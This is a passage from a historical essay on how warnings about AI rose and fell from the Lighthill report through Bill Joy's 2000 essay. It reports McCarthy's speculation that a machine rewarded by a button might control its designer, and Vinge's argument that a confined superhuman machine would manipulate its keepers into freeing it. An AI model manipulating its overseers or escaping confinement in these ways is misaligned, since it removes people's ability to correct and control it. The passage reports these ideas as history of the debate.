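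Lighthill's independence is open to question. Agar shows that the council gave him an initial steer, and Haigh's column in Communications of the ACM goes further, saying the report was commissioned to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory. Bushell (2025), the Royal Society's archivist, adds in *Brain boxes* that Edinburgh and Sussex both wanted the council to buy them expensive American computers. Michie's department was also quarrelling internally, and one of its senior members, Christopher Longuet-Higgins, took Lighthill's side and left for Sussex in 1974. Agar thinks Lighthill must have taken his scheme from Michie himself, who had once drawn the field for the same council as a dumbbell with a question mark on the bridge between its two ends. But none of this shows that Lighthill was wrong about the results, since Simon's forecasts had failed and so had machine translation,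 at greater cost.

Lighthill also touched on control. The long-term aims he listed for category A included programs to help governments and companies plan, and he remarked that it would always be very hard to show that such a program's decisions must be acceptable. Wiener had made much the same point as a warning, but Lighthill treated it as one more obstacle to useful results.

Bushell writes that funding for basic AI research in Britain dried up quickly after Lighthill's report was published. According to the textbook history that Muehlhauser quotes, the government ended support at all but two universities. Lighthill maintained in 1982 that his report had helped AI at Edinburgh flourish, with Michie sidelined.

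In the United States the cuts had another cause. During the Vietnam War, Congress worried that the military had too much influence over universities, and in 1973 it barred ARPA from funding research without a direct military purpose. The agency added "Defense" to its name, becoming DARPA, and attached more conditions to its grants. Haigh gives no figure for the loss and doubts that Lighthill's attack on one British laboratory had much to do with it. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson, whose history Muehlhauser also quotes, thought that hopes of useful applications sustained the field's overall funding through the decade.

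### Michie's poll

In 1972, with Lighthill's investigation under way or just finished, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI gave their opinions about its future. Michie published the results in *Nature* in February 1973. Muehlhauser, using a fuller table, reports that 27 percent expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32 percent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent later (the total exceeds 100 because of rounding). Most thought success would enrich human culture.

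Another question was about the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who answered called the risk "negligible". Most of the others chose "substantial", and a few chose "overwhelming".

Michie's article gives almost no detail about how the poll worked. *Michie Survey*, a summary by AI Impacts, a research group that collects AI forecasts, says it is unclear whether he ran the poll himself. *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents* (Powell, 2023), a study based on archives in Britain and the United States, shows that he did, since he had given out the same questionnaire at a meeting he organised in June 1972. Michie did not explain how he chose the 67 people or how many others he asked. Respondents apparently picked a date without giving odds, and a "takeover" could mean many things. Michie wrote that nobody yet had an objective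 basis for such predictions and that he could only record opinions.

Michie's poll suggests, but doesn't prove, that some specialists worried about a takeover by machines they thought were decades away. About 18 of the 67 respondents (27 percent) expected human-level machines within 20 years. If everyone answered both questions, about 33 people saw more than a negligible risk of takeover, so at least 15 of them must have expected the machines to take more than 20 years. But Michie doesn't say how many people answered the takeover question. If only 36 did, the worried half could all have been people who expected the machines within 20 years.

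Even with these limits, the result is striking. Researchers were supposedly losing confidence in their field that year, yet roughly half of the specialists who answered saw at least a substantial risk that machines would take over. Michie reported this in one sentence near the end of a technical article.

### The meeting at Villa Serbelloni

Michie had wanted a proper discussion of these dangers since 1970, when he began writing to the Rockefeller Foundation, an American charity, about a conference. In April 1971 he planned to call it "The Social Responsibility of the Machine Intelligence Worker". It would be about threats to humanity, including unemployment, military dangers and damage to people's view of their own minds.

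Ten men met at the foundation's villa on Lake Como from 11 to 15 June 1972. By then the meeting's title was "The Social Implications of Machine Intelligence Research". A title about implications rather than responsibility allowed them to discuss what might happen without asking what researchers ought to do, or perhaps stop doing. Implications, as Powell points out, may also be good.

Nine of the ten came from computing, among them McCarthy and researchers from IBM, Xerox and Mitsubishi. The tenth was Lord Balfour of Burleigh, a Bank of Scotland director with a personal interest in the subject. The villa's director thought the group badly needed anthropologists, political scientists and philosophers. Michie's wife Jean, a psychologist, attended, but the director counted her among the wives as a "non-conferee". Michie chose Good's 1965 paper for the reading, but not Wiener's *Science* article.

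Cordell Green of Stanford wrote up the discussion. His list of risks included:

- loss of freedom, as people hand decisions over to machines
- loss of control, because people can't understand complex systems
- automatic networks that run cities with no regard for human values
- help for "political megalomaniacs"
- a "democratic tyranny" with better ways to detect, persuade and coerce people
- "international cut-throat competition in machine intelligence"

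Most of these risks don't require a machine that outthinks people. Michie expanded on the risk to cities in *Nature*. He warned that telephones, traffic, sewage, banks and police would come to depend on connected computers that planned for themselves, and that nobody would fully understand or control them. Wiener had earlier raised the same problem about nuclear war. Michie suggested auditing programs, and research on programs that could explain other programs.

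The group's signed conclusion was much weaker than the list, and nobody committed to further work. The group wrote that computing and automation were having increasingly important social consequences, but that machine intelligence itself needed more time to be "developed to any significant degree".

Powell attributes to McCarthy the view that it was "too early to speculate", but her source is a 2016 book by the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, who also wrote that he refused to attend. Powell shows from the foundation's records that he was there. The evidence for the exact phrase is therefore weak, though Balfour and the villa's director both recorded similar doubts in June 1972.

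McCarthy thought policy on human-level AI could wait until people knew enough to build it, and in his planned speech he wrote that AI would help people understand "the consequences of alternate policies". But he speculated that a self-improving system could be dangerous if its makers did not understand the improvements. He also speculated that if a machine were programmed to get its designer to press a reward button, controlling the designer might be easier than pleasing him. He considered existing work of this kind too primitive to be a threat.

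His case for waiting resembles Samuel's answer to Wiener, that people who can build a clever machine will also know how to control it. His argument depends on researchers understanding intelligence before they reproduce it, as McCarthy recommended and expected. If they get a machine to work before they understand it, it may be too late to make policy.

Michie asked for £4,000 for a two-year study of the subject, although Balfour told him the others showed little support for it. He tried to reconvene the group on the Greek island of Spetsai in 1974, 1975 and 1976, but failed each time for lack of money and participants. In frustration he turned to people outside AI, inviting an Oxford historian and the Labour politician Shirley Williams. He raised the subject again at a workshop in Leningrad in 1977.

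### Did fear for funding mute the meeting?

Powell calls the claim that it was too early "disingenuous", and argues that threats to funding were part of the motive. Her evidence is mostly about timing. In April 1971 Michie was planning to discuss only threats. Flowers wrote to Lighthill that September. In February 1972 Michie complained in a letter that Lighthill should either "be for us" or "get with it", and by June the meeting covered benefits as well as risks, including aids for artists and a major contribution to science. Michie was about to lose his grants, so he had good reason to show that his work was useful.

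This plausibly explains the change in framing, but it explains the muted conclusion less well. Michie had more to lose from Lighthill than anyone else in the group, yet he was the member who kept trying to continue. He published his warning about cities in *Nature* in February 1973, at the height of his dispute with Lighthill, which suggests he did not think that talking about danger would cost him money.

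The other members had much less reason to fear Lighthill. Only one, Peter Landin of Queen Mary College in London, also belonged to a British university. Five of the ten worked for companies or a bank. Powell notes that public money for basic research was becoming scarcer in America too, which may have made the American academics cautious, but the law restricting ARPA did not come until a year later.

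A simpler explanation for most of them is that they believed in the research, did not want limits on it and thought human-level machines were a long way off. Those views could be sincere and also convenient. Powell herself writes that further research is needed to establish how faith in AI and worry about money combined in each case.

### Weizenbaum's critique

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computing professor at MIT and the decade's best-known critic, objected to things computers could already do. In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, mainly by turning people's statements back into questions. Haigh, in *Artificial Intelligence*, a set of lecture slides on the history of the name, calls it "absurdly simple", but people found the illusion of conversation captivating. Weizenbaum was alarmed that they confided in it, and that some psychiatrists hoped to automate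 therapy.

In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Joseph Weizenbaum argued that people should not give some tasks to computers even if computers can do them. Judges and therapists need to understand other people, and he thought that understanding came from living a human life. In his view, handing their decisions to a computer, however well it calculates, treats people as less than human. He also argued that institutions already relied on large programs that nobody fully understood. When one of these produced a bad decision, its users could blame the computer and nobody took responsibility.

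Neither argument involves a machine smarter than people or a predicted date. The first is a moral claim, and readers who care only about results can reject it. If a program gives fairer sentences than judges do, they will want to know what the defendant has lost. Richard Gregory, a psychologist who had worked with Michie at Edinburgh, also argued in 1971 that measuring outcomes could not settle whether to have a machine judge, because that was a moral question. Weizenbaum's second argument is easier to test, and it overlaps with what the Serbelloni group feared. Michie had put an earlier article of Weizenbaum's on the meeting's reading list.

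Their reactions to the book were still hostile. McCarthy called his review "An Unreasonable Book". Michie wrote that any committed scientist who believed in reason and technology would react against "Weizenbaum's demagogy". Michie had himself warned of systems that nobody understood, so that part of the argument is unlikely to have offended him. But the group at the villa had recommended more research as the remedy, while Weizenbaum wanted his colleagues to leave some projects alone. He also called them the "artificial intelligentsia" and accused them of never questioning what their work did to people.

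In his slides, Haigh credits Weizenbaum, Dreyfus and others with helping to move AI in the 1970s away from general reasoning methods and towards the problem of representing knowledge. AI researchers could accept that their methods were poor more easily than that some of the work was morally wrong. Weizenbaum had made no forecast that could fail, but this did not make researchers any more willing to listen.

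### More members, fewer forecasts

Haigh's figures in Communications of the ACM are hard to reconcile with the usual account that the field was shrinking during this period. SIGART, the special-interest group for AI in the main American computing society, had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978 it had 3,500, so it grew about 23 percent a year during what are supposed to be the worst years. The society as a whole grew by less than 50 percent between 1969 and 1978. Use of the phrase "artificial intelligence" in books also rose steadily through the 1970s, after stalling in the mid-1960s, which are usually described as a golden age.

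Membership of such a group is cheap, so the figures are a better measure of interest than of funding, and they are little evidence about Britain. Haigh accepts that a few famous laboratories probably suffered from DARPA's new rules. Their researchers gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs, which would explain why the period is remembered as a winter even though most people in the field never experienced one. The evidence is strong enough to reject a general collapse in the United States, but it doesn't rule out that the best-known researchers lost money and standing.

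The warnings about takeover had come largely from this small group. Minsky and McCarthy ran leading laboratories, and Michie ran Britain's most important one. The same people had set the public's expectations of human-level machines, and from the early 1970s most of them became careful about such predictions. Muehlhauser found that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as possible within a few decades. The collection of forecasts he studied includes only three that individuals published between 1971 and 1992. He warns that a narrow circle of people assembled the collection, so it may omit some forecasts, but the histories he read agree that experts became more cautious.

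In the 1970s the field of AI grew, but its leaders' largest ambition went out of fashion, and warnings about takeover declined with it. The simplest hypothesis, that such warnings rise and fall with the standing of AI, therefore needs some refinement. Nobody had refuted the arguments about reward buttons or rival powers, but new researchers were joining a field that increasingly worked on narrow problems, and the possibility that a machine might keep people as pets seemed to have little to do with their work.

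## 1980 to 1992: expert systems and warnings that AI would fail

The second boom centered on a narrower product than the first, the expert system. This was a program that imitated one kind of specialist, such as a doctor diagnosing blood infections, by applying rules of the form "if these signs are present, suspect this cause". To build one, a "knowledge engineer" interviewed the specialist, wrote down candidate rules and ran them on test cases. When the program made a mistake, the engineer traced the chain of rules behind it and asked the specialist what to change. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, who had helped create DENDRAL, claimed that such a program soon worked as well as the human expert and needed only a few hundred well-chosen rules to do so.

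Companies liked the idea of expert systems because human experts are scarce and expensive. Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, describes XCON, the example that salesmen and journalists nearly always used. XCON began with 480 rules and turned customers' orders for a large computer into exact lists of parts. Its owner, the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), said XCON and a sister program saved over $40 million a year. According to a textbook history that Muehlhauser quotes, the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

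### A threat from Japan

At a conference in Tokyo in 1981, Japan presented its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build computers that could reason and understand language. Feigenbaum gave a keynote there, praising the project and calling for more international collaboration. According to Garvey, Feigenbaum then went home and toured American computer science departments at his own expense to warn them about the project.

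In *The Fifth Generation* (1983), Edward Feigenbaum and the science writer Pamela McCorduck argued that knowledge was replacing raw materials as the source of wealth, and that Japan, which had few raw materials, had no choice but to seek control of the knowledge industry. They concluded that Japan's national AI project was a bid to become the world's leading industrial power. They warned that if the United States did not respond, it would become "the first great postindustrial agrarian society".

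Reviewers repeated the alarm. The Christian Science Monitor's *The great race* described a contest with 40 Japanese researchers and their "flamboyant leader". Birss, in *Computers that think in Japanese?*, called the book "a call to arms" and quoted the British computer maker Clive Sinclair, who wrote of the race, "If we lose, we are out of the game."

Governments provided funding even though the book's argument jumps from Japan's needs to the purpose of this particular project. Garvey points out that the project was basic research with no plans for commercial products. John McCarthy, in a draft *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983), read the project as an attempt to stop copying foreign technology and do some original science.

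| Programme | Sum |
|---|---|
| Fifth Generation (Japan) | $500 million over ten years |
| Strategic Computing Initiative (United States, run by DARPA) | $1 billion over ten years |
| Alvey (Britain) | $500 million |
| ESPRIT (European Community) | $1.5 billion over five years |

The three Western programmes had a combined budget six times that of the Japanese one, though all three also funded work outside AI, such as chip design. Thirteen American companies also formed a research consortium. Garvey reports that the size of the American programme inspired the European one, so by then governments were reacting to each other as much as to Japan. In Britain, the Alvey programme restored the funding that AI had lost after Lighthill's report.

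Feigenbaum said in 2007 that the book "definitely helped sell" Strategic Computing by winning over congressional staff, though he had a reason to claim credit. The book quotes a Pentagon official who was ready to fund an American version if someone could think of "a good defense application". That offer must have come before the book, so the book probably made an existing plan easier to get through Congress.

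This is Garvey's main example of threats replacing promises that had lost their value. To show how they lost it, he quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who recalled that researchers in the first boom felt they could not promise less in a new proposal than in the last one. Moravec said they therefore promised more each time, until ARPA decided to teach some of them a lesson.

The problem with Garvey's thesis is that promises about AI were selling very well again by the early 1980s. One founder recalled that a new expert-system company seemed to appear every week, and Feigenbaum co-founded three companies himself. DARPA sold Strategic Computing to Congress by promising direct military applications. *The Fifth Generation* also makes many promises, including mechanical doctors and a newspaper that detects its reader's mood. Garvey's thesis works better in a weaker form, that the threat gave governments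 a reason to pay for promises they might otherwise have doubted.

When Japan's economy slumped in the early 1990s and its machines had not taken over, many American computer scientists claimed they had always known the threat was false. Few asked what the West's own programmes had achieved. The false alarm did little visible harm to Feigenbaum's reputation, and in 1994 he shared the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for his technical work.

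### Weizenbaum's review

Joseph Weizenbaum, who in 1976 had argued that people should keep some decisions away from computers, reviewed the book for The New York Review of Books in October 1983. He quoted Simon and Newell's 1958 claim that thinking machines already existed, and observed that by this account the Japanese were aiming at something Americans had nearly achieved 25 years earlier. He thought the ambition was as absurd as ever. He predicted that Japan would build some remarkable hardware, but "nothing radically in advance of American designs".

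Weizenbaum also asked what the money was for. After quoting the Pentagon official, Feigenbaum and McCorduck insist that there are "other compelling reasons" for the project, but Weizenbaum read the remaining 40 pages and found only military reasons. He wanted students to know that most of the companies eager to hire them were working on faster and more reliable ways to kill people.

Weizenbaum also worried that people would accept the machines. The book describes a robot that keeps old people company and never tires of their stories. He objected that the robot would be lying to them, since it would understand nothing. He wrote that whether people would give up their own judgement for such conveniences was a question about people, not about the power of computers.

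In an exchange that December, Feigenbaum and McCorduck called Weizenbaum "the Torquemada of computing" and said that his friends in the field were bored with him and that the robot had been a joke. They did not answer his technical criticisms. Weizenbaum replied that the robot could and would be built, and that it fitted the rest of their book. He was therefore predicting both that AI would fall far short of human understanding and that people would let it into their lives anyway. These predictions are compatible, and the second is alarming because the machines would only seem to understand.

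### Computers in charge of weapons

Other critics addressed the military programmes directly. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) grew out of a mailing list that researchers at Xerox's laboratory in Palo Alto started in 1981 because they feared nuclear war. Finn and DuPont (2020), in *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism*, trace its history through archives and interviews.

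Strategic Computing had three planned applications: a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for pilots and a system to help manage a group of warships in battle. In 1984 three of CPSR's leaders, Severo Ornstein, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman, attacked the programme in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. They argued that AI systems, like all computer systems, "may act inappropriately in unanticipated situations". They considered this a fundamental limit and concluded that nobody should use such systems for decisions where a mistake could be devastating.

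The argument still allows for many other uses of AI. If XCON left a cable out of an order, DEC could send it later. Battles are less predictable than computer orders and offer fewer chances to correct mistakes.

CPSR's members disagreed about whether to argue that the military use of computers was wrong or that it would not work. Smith and others preferred the technical argument, which became the main public one, and Finn and DuPont think it explains much of the group's authority. Many organisations objected to the arms race, but CPSR's members were computer specialists telling the public that computers were unreliable, and some of them lost work as a result. But they did not persuade their profession. Strategic Computing had broad support among computer scientists, including some of CPSR's neighbours at Xerox.

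The group's most useful ally, David Parnas, did not share its politics. He was a software engineer with more than eight years' work on programs for military aircraft. In March 1983 President Reagan had asked scientists for a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete", which led to the Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars", a plan to shoot down Soviet missiles in flight. Parnas joined a panel of nine scientists advising on its computers. *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* (Mohr, 1985) reported a fee of $1,000 a day. Parnas resigned on 28 June 1985 and sent the government eight short essays explaining why.

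In Parnas (1985), in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, the case begins with the difference between software and other machinery. In a bridge or an amplifier, a small change in the load or signal causes a small change in the result, so an engineer who has tested a few points can trust the ones in between. Software offers no such assurance, because a single altered digit can send a program down an entirely different path. Nor can anyone test every path. A program with n independent yes-or-no conditions has

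N = 2ⁿ

combinations of them. With 60 conditions, a tester who checked a billion combinations a second would need more than 36 years.

Parnas argued that programs become reliable because people use them, find the faults and fix them. The Navy flew programmers out to its ships by helicopter, and programmers in Vietnam left notes about faults on the walls of the trucks that carried the computers. A missile shield could not be made reliable this way, he argued, because nobody could test it under realistic conditions and its first real use would be in a war too short for repairs. Its programmers would have to make assumptions about warheads and decoys that the Soviet Union could change on the day of an attack, and parts of the network might already have been destroyed by then.

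Parnas then assessed the proposed remedies. Mathematical proofs of correctness had worked only for programs of under 500 lines, and a proof would not help if the specification was wrong. He found the rule-based kind of AI "dangerous". The rules that experts give are inconsistent and incomplete, so programmers add another rule whenever a case goes wrong and end up with a program whose behaviour nobody can predict. He had read that XCON itself had become "a maintenance nightmare". Expert systems also need experts, and he doubted that anyone could reliably tell a warhead from a decoy in flight.

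He concluded that even if the software worked, nobody could ever be confident that it did. This is a strong argument against Reagan's stated aim, because a country cannot treat nuclear weapons as obsolete while it doubts its shield. It is a weaker argument against a more modest aim, because a shield that might stop some of the missiles could still be worth having, provided its owners did not act as if it would stop them all.

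Parnas said that his conclusions did not rest on politics, and he had given up well-paid work to publish them, so he was hard to dismiss as a pacifist or a self-promoter. His resignation received wide coverage in North America and Europe, according to the introduction to *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors*, a 1987 interview with him. Scientific American's *The Development of Software for Ballistic-Missile Defense*, published in December 1985, also warned that reliable software for the system might be impossible. Bowyer (2002) was still using a 1985 debate with Parnas to teach students about safety-critical software. The government nevertheless spent $22 billion on the programme over eight years.

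### Why failure helped these critics

A warning that machines will take over loses force when the machines disappoint. CPSR's warning gained force, because every program that broke down was evidence for it. The risk it described has two parts:

P(disaster) = P(commanders rely on the system) × P(it fails, given that they do)

Poor results make a system more likely to fail, but they can also make commanders less likely to rely on it, since its faults are obvious. The warning is therefore most urgent when AI is good enough to sell but not good enough to trust, which fairly describes AI in the mid-1980s. Suchman later told Tech Policy Press' *AI and National Security* that Strategic Computing was very similar to many current projects, and some of today's warnings about present harms are also about people relying on AI that does not work well enough.

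CPSR's membership only roughly fits this account. It peaked at 3,100 in 1988 and 1989, when expert systems were failing and the critics looked right, then fell to 2,100 by 1991. Finn and DuPont attribute the decline mainly to the end of the Cold War, after which arguments about the reliability of military software seemed less pressing. The group's credibility had depended at least as much on fear of nuclear war as on the state of AI.

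### The 1984 panel

AI researchers also worried that the field would fail, mostly because failure would hurt their funding. Patrick Winston, who ran MIT's AI laboratory, told *Fortune* in 1982 that a fad would raise "romantic expectations" and end in great disappointment, "as happened before". The term "AI winter" came from a panel held by the American Association for Artificial Intelligence two years later. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) contains the transcript.

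Drew McDermott of Yale opened by describing a worst case for the next five years, in which Strategic Computing collapses because its vehicles fail to roll, the Fifth Generation achieves nothing, every start-up fails, large companies lose interest, and researchers hurriedly rename their projects. He added that he did not think this or even a milder version was very likely.

Roger Schank, also of Yale, was gloomier and explained how AI research might lose its funding. Large companies were setting up AI groups, and many of the staff had little more training than reading a book on the subject. When these groups produced less than expected, the companies' presidents would complain to senior people at the Defense Department, and research funding would disappear. A DARPA official had told him that the agency had more research money than researchers to fund. Schank had recently founded a software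 company himself, and admitted that he had not done in ten years what he had once expected to do in that time.

Others were calmer. DARPA's Ron Ohlander expected some companies to fail but thought government funding would probably grow. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon, who had designed XCON, doubted that disappointed customers would turn against AI, because he thought they would become better informed. An audience member then asked him for successful expert systems other than his own. He named several but could not say how much they were used or how much money they saved, which was a bad sign for an industry with so many new companies.

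One businessman in the audience said that his large company was already trying to drop the term "AI".

### The real winter

Most of the worst case came true when predicted. DARPA gave up its self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987 and later moved its computing money to high-performance numerical work, although its speech recognition research had gone well. Budget cuts were also a factor. Several companies sold expensive computers built to run Lisp, the main programming language of AI, but their market collapsed from 1987 as cheaper general-purpose machines caught up.

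Expert systems failed because they cost too much to maintain, a more ordinary reason than critics of military AI had feared. Someone had to keep revising the rules as facts and products changed, so companies that had bought a program to replace experts ended up hiring new ones. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining the rules and software for its systems. Few other companies could afford that, especially as the boom had raised wages for people with AI skills. Haigh contrasts this with relational databases, another bold idea that university-linked start-ups brought to market in the same period. They became standard in business and made Oracle one of the world's most successful companies.

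Haigh, who denies that there was an AI winter in the 1970s, says this one was real and lasted two decades. By 2010, English-language books mentioned artificial intelligence less than a third as often as they had at the peak. No AI researcher won the Turing Award from 1995 to 2010. Work on neural networks continued under names such as "machine learning" and "pattern recognition", much as McDermott had imagined.

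These measures track AI's reputation better than its research. AI was gaining ground in teaching while it was losing its market. In 1991 the main American computing societies recommended that all computer science students learn some AI. South Korea's AI funding and publications rose through the late 1980s and early 1990s. The AI winter was real, but it was largely a collapse of AI's market and reputation in the United States and Britain.

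McDermott presented his scenario as unlikely, though it now reads like an accurate forecast. Schank deserves more credit as a forecaster, because he said he thought doomsday was coming and identified the weakness of the corporate groups. Nobody on the panel foresaw how much it would cost to maintain the rules.

### What became of the fear of takeover

The boom did little to make the older warning that machines might escape human control more credible. Muehlhauser concludes that the hype of the early 1980s was mainly about useful narrow programs. An expert system that diagnosed blood infections perfectly could still do nothing else, and its makers could read its rules. The boldest exception was Cyc, a project that the American consortium funded. Its leader, Doug Lenat, hoped that after about 2,000 person-years of entering everyday knowledge by hand, the program could learn the rest by reading,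 but it never got that far.

Ordinary people were still afraid of computers. Mitchell Waldrop, a journalist on the 1984 panel, had just spent several days discussing AI with members of the public at a seminar run by the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov. He found their fears as exaggerated as their hopes, though not groundless. They worried about surveillance and about becoming cogs in a faceless system. They also feared losing their jobs and becoming superfluous, which Waldrop called "the Frankenstein Anxiety". He did not list a fear that machines would seize power. Waldrop urged AI researchers to take a position on these worries, as physicists had on arms control. The other panellists' opening remarks dealt almost entirely with expectations, money and research.

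Takeover stories were also of no use to CPSR, the best-organised group of critics. Its credibility came from telling the public how limited computers were, and claiming that they might soon outwit everyone would have undermined that credibility.

Muehlhauser found three forecasts of human-level machines published from 1971 to 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI researcher David Waltz. Both men estimated the brain's computing power and extrapolated the trend in computer hardware to predict when machines would match it. None of the forecasts depended on expert systems, and hardware kept improving after the expert systems market disappeared.

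## 1993 to 2011: warnings from outside a field out of favour

Attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, fell until about 1999 and did not fully recover until the early 2010s. Grants also became harder to get. Researchers continued to do useful work in speech recognition, machine translation and reading handwritten digits. But Rodney Brooks, who took over MIT's AI laboratory in 1997, complained, "Nobody talks about replicating the full gamut of human intelligence any more" (quoted in Haigh, *Between the Booms*, Communications of the ACM). Muehlhauser knows of no survey between Michie's in 1972 and one in 2005 that asked experts when human-level AI might arrive.

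In the 1990s, a close-knit group of futurists used mailing lists such as Extropy Chat and SL4 to discuss machines that would surpass people. They made 18 of the 65 forecasts in the collection Muehlhauser studied.

### Vinge's thirty years

The word "singularity", a favourite of futurists, came from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) forecast that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. "Shortly after," he wrote, "the human era will be ended." The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge gave dates, saying he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

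His confidence came mostly from computer hardware, which had improved steadily for decades. At a workshop in 1992, most participants thought that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. One minority thought the largest machines were already within a factor of a thousand of it. Another suspected that single neurons do far more than people assume, which could leave computers short by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every 18 months, a thousandfold gap closes in about 15 years and a ten-billionfold gap in about 50, well after 2030.

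Vinge also described what he would expect to see if he were wrong. Hardware would level off in the early 2000s because engineers could no longer manage the complexity of their designs, and nothing would ever "wake up". In 2007 he returned to the subject in a talk, "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?", which he lists in his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. Few forecasters have done as much to help readers check their predictions. The thirty years he gave ended in 2023 without a superhuman machine, but his range of dates has a few years left.

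Vinge warned that if such a machine were built, nobody could safely confine it. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Each hour for the masters would give the prisoner 114 years to devise "helpful advice" that happened to lead to freedom. He argued that building strict rules into the machine would not work either, because the rules would make it less capable and competition would favour machines without them. For the same reason, he thought a law against building it would only ensure that somebody else built it first. He considered human extinction one possible result.

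Vinge compared a confined machine to a prisoner in a house, who wants to get out because the reader would want to. He gave no reason why a machine would care about getting out, and Wiener's comparison to Greek slaves had the same problem.

He did predict his own reception. For a while yet, he wrote, critics of machine intelligence would "have good press".

### Moravec and Warwick

Hans Moravec of Carnegie Mellon University supplied much of the arithmetic. In *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999) he estimated the brain's computing power from the retina, the best-understood piece of it. Programs that pick out edges and movement as well as the retina does need about 1,000 million instructions per second (MIPS), and the whole brain is very roughly 100,000 times larger:

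1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS

Moravec expected cheap computers to reach this figure in the 2020s, and robots to rival human intelligence by about the middle of the century. His calculation estimated when the hardware would be available but didn't show how to write the software.

Moravec expected machines to displace people and did not mind, because he saw them as humanity's descendants. Salon's *Killjoy* (2000) reports that he argued at a Stanford forum in 2000 that the machines would be a higher form of evolution that people should be proud to bring about, even if they wiped humanity out. Others accepted his forecasts but concluded that this future was something to fear.

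Kevin Warwick was professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, where his laboratory's robots were small wheeled devices that learned to avoid obstacles. His *March of the Machines* (1997) includes a scenario for 2050 in which machines rule and keep people as labourers. He argued that people dominate other animals because they are more intelligent, and that machines more intelligent than people would dominate them in turn.

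British newspapers and broadcasters covered Warwick often, and even more after a surgeon put a chip in his arm in 1998. The technology site The Register named him "Captain Cyborg". When the Royal Institution chose him to give its televised Christmas lectures in 2000, the AI researcher Simon Colton objected that Warwick did not speak for the field and that giving him such influence endangered the public's view of science. Critics could call Vinge an outsider, but Warwick had a university chair and built robots, so they called him a showman. This criticism was easy to make because he went straight from robots that avoid walls to predictions of robots that rule the world. Other researchers probably learned from his fame that talking about machine takeover would lose them their colleagues' respect.

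One exception came from the mainstream of the field. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig ended *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995) with a short section on what would happen if AI succeeded. They borrowed the idea from David Lodge's novel *Small World*, in which a young man disconcerts a panel of literary theorists by asking what would follow if they were right. Russell and Norvig allowed for both good and bad outcomes and drew no firm conclusion. The book quickly became the standard undergraduate text, so a generation of AI students had the question in their textbook.

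### Bill Joy at the top of the market

The Nasdaq, a US stock index full of technology companies, closed at its peak on Friday 10 March 2000. The following Monday, *Wired*, which had until then celebrated the digital age, went on sale with a 20,000-word essay by Bill Joy called "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". Joy was chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems and had co-chaired a presidential commission on information technology. *From Internet Scientist, a Preview of Extinction* (Garreau, 2000), an article in *The Washington Post*, reported that Joy thought new technologies could cause "something like extinction" within two generations. Somebody forwarded the article to the SL4 list the same day.

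Joy was worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building things atom by atom) and robotics. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large plants, but he expected all three of these technologies to depend on information, so that anyone with a good enough computer could design something dangerous. He told Salon that within 20 or 30 years, "probably sooner", personal computers would be a million times as powerful and "crazy people" could make new diseases. Unlike a bomb, which goes off once, a virus or a self-replicating machine could keep spreading after its maker had lost control of it, perhaps after an honest mistake. In Walker's *An Interview with Bill Joy*, he added that a defender would have to stop every such virus, including unknown ones.

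Joy's remedy was "relinquishment", meaning that scientists should give up some kinds of research altogether, as the United States had given up biological weapons. Markoff (2000), in *The New York Times*, noted that such warnings usually came from social critics or scientists outside the mainstream. Joy was asking his own industry to hold back during its most profitable months to date, so self-interest is a poor explanation for his warning.

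Superintelligent robots, which might compete with people for resources, were only one of his three dangers, and engineered disease was much easier to imagine. Weeks later, the company Celera announced that it had finished sequencing the human genome. People were therefore paying attention to the risks of AI partly because of biology, and they were doing so during a boom in internet companies.

The article got what Karin (2000), the director of a supercomputing partnership, called "a lot of buzz", including a segment on CNN. About 1,000 people crowded into the Stanford forum to hear Joy. Salon reported that the audience responded well but his fellow scientists were unconvinced. He sent the article to a few hundred senior people at Sun and received about 25 replies, all supportive. Nathan Myhrvold of Microsoft told Markoff that people had always made apocalyptic predictions about technology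 because change frightened them. That is a fair reason for initial scepticism, but it doesn't address what Joy said about technologies that copy themselves.

Brown and Duguid (2000) gave a fuller answer in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*. John Seely Brown directed Xerox's laboratory in Palo Alto, and Paul Duguid studied the social side of technology at Berkeley. They accused Joy of tunnel vision because he projected each technology forward as if nobody would do anything about it. They wrote that futurists count "1, 2, 3 … a million", treating every step after the first as trivial. In the 1950s enthusiasts had predicted a small nuclear plant in every home, but protesters, regulators, treaties and the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl slowed nuclear power "to a crawl". Genetically modified food had looked unstoppable a year earlier, but boycotts were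 now hurting the companies that sold it.

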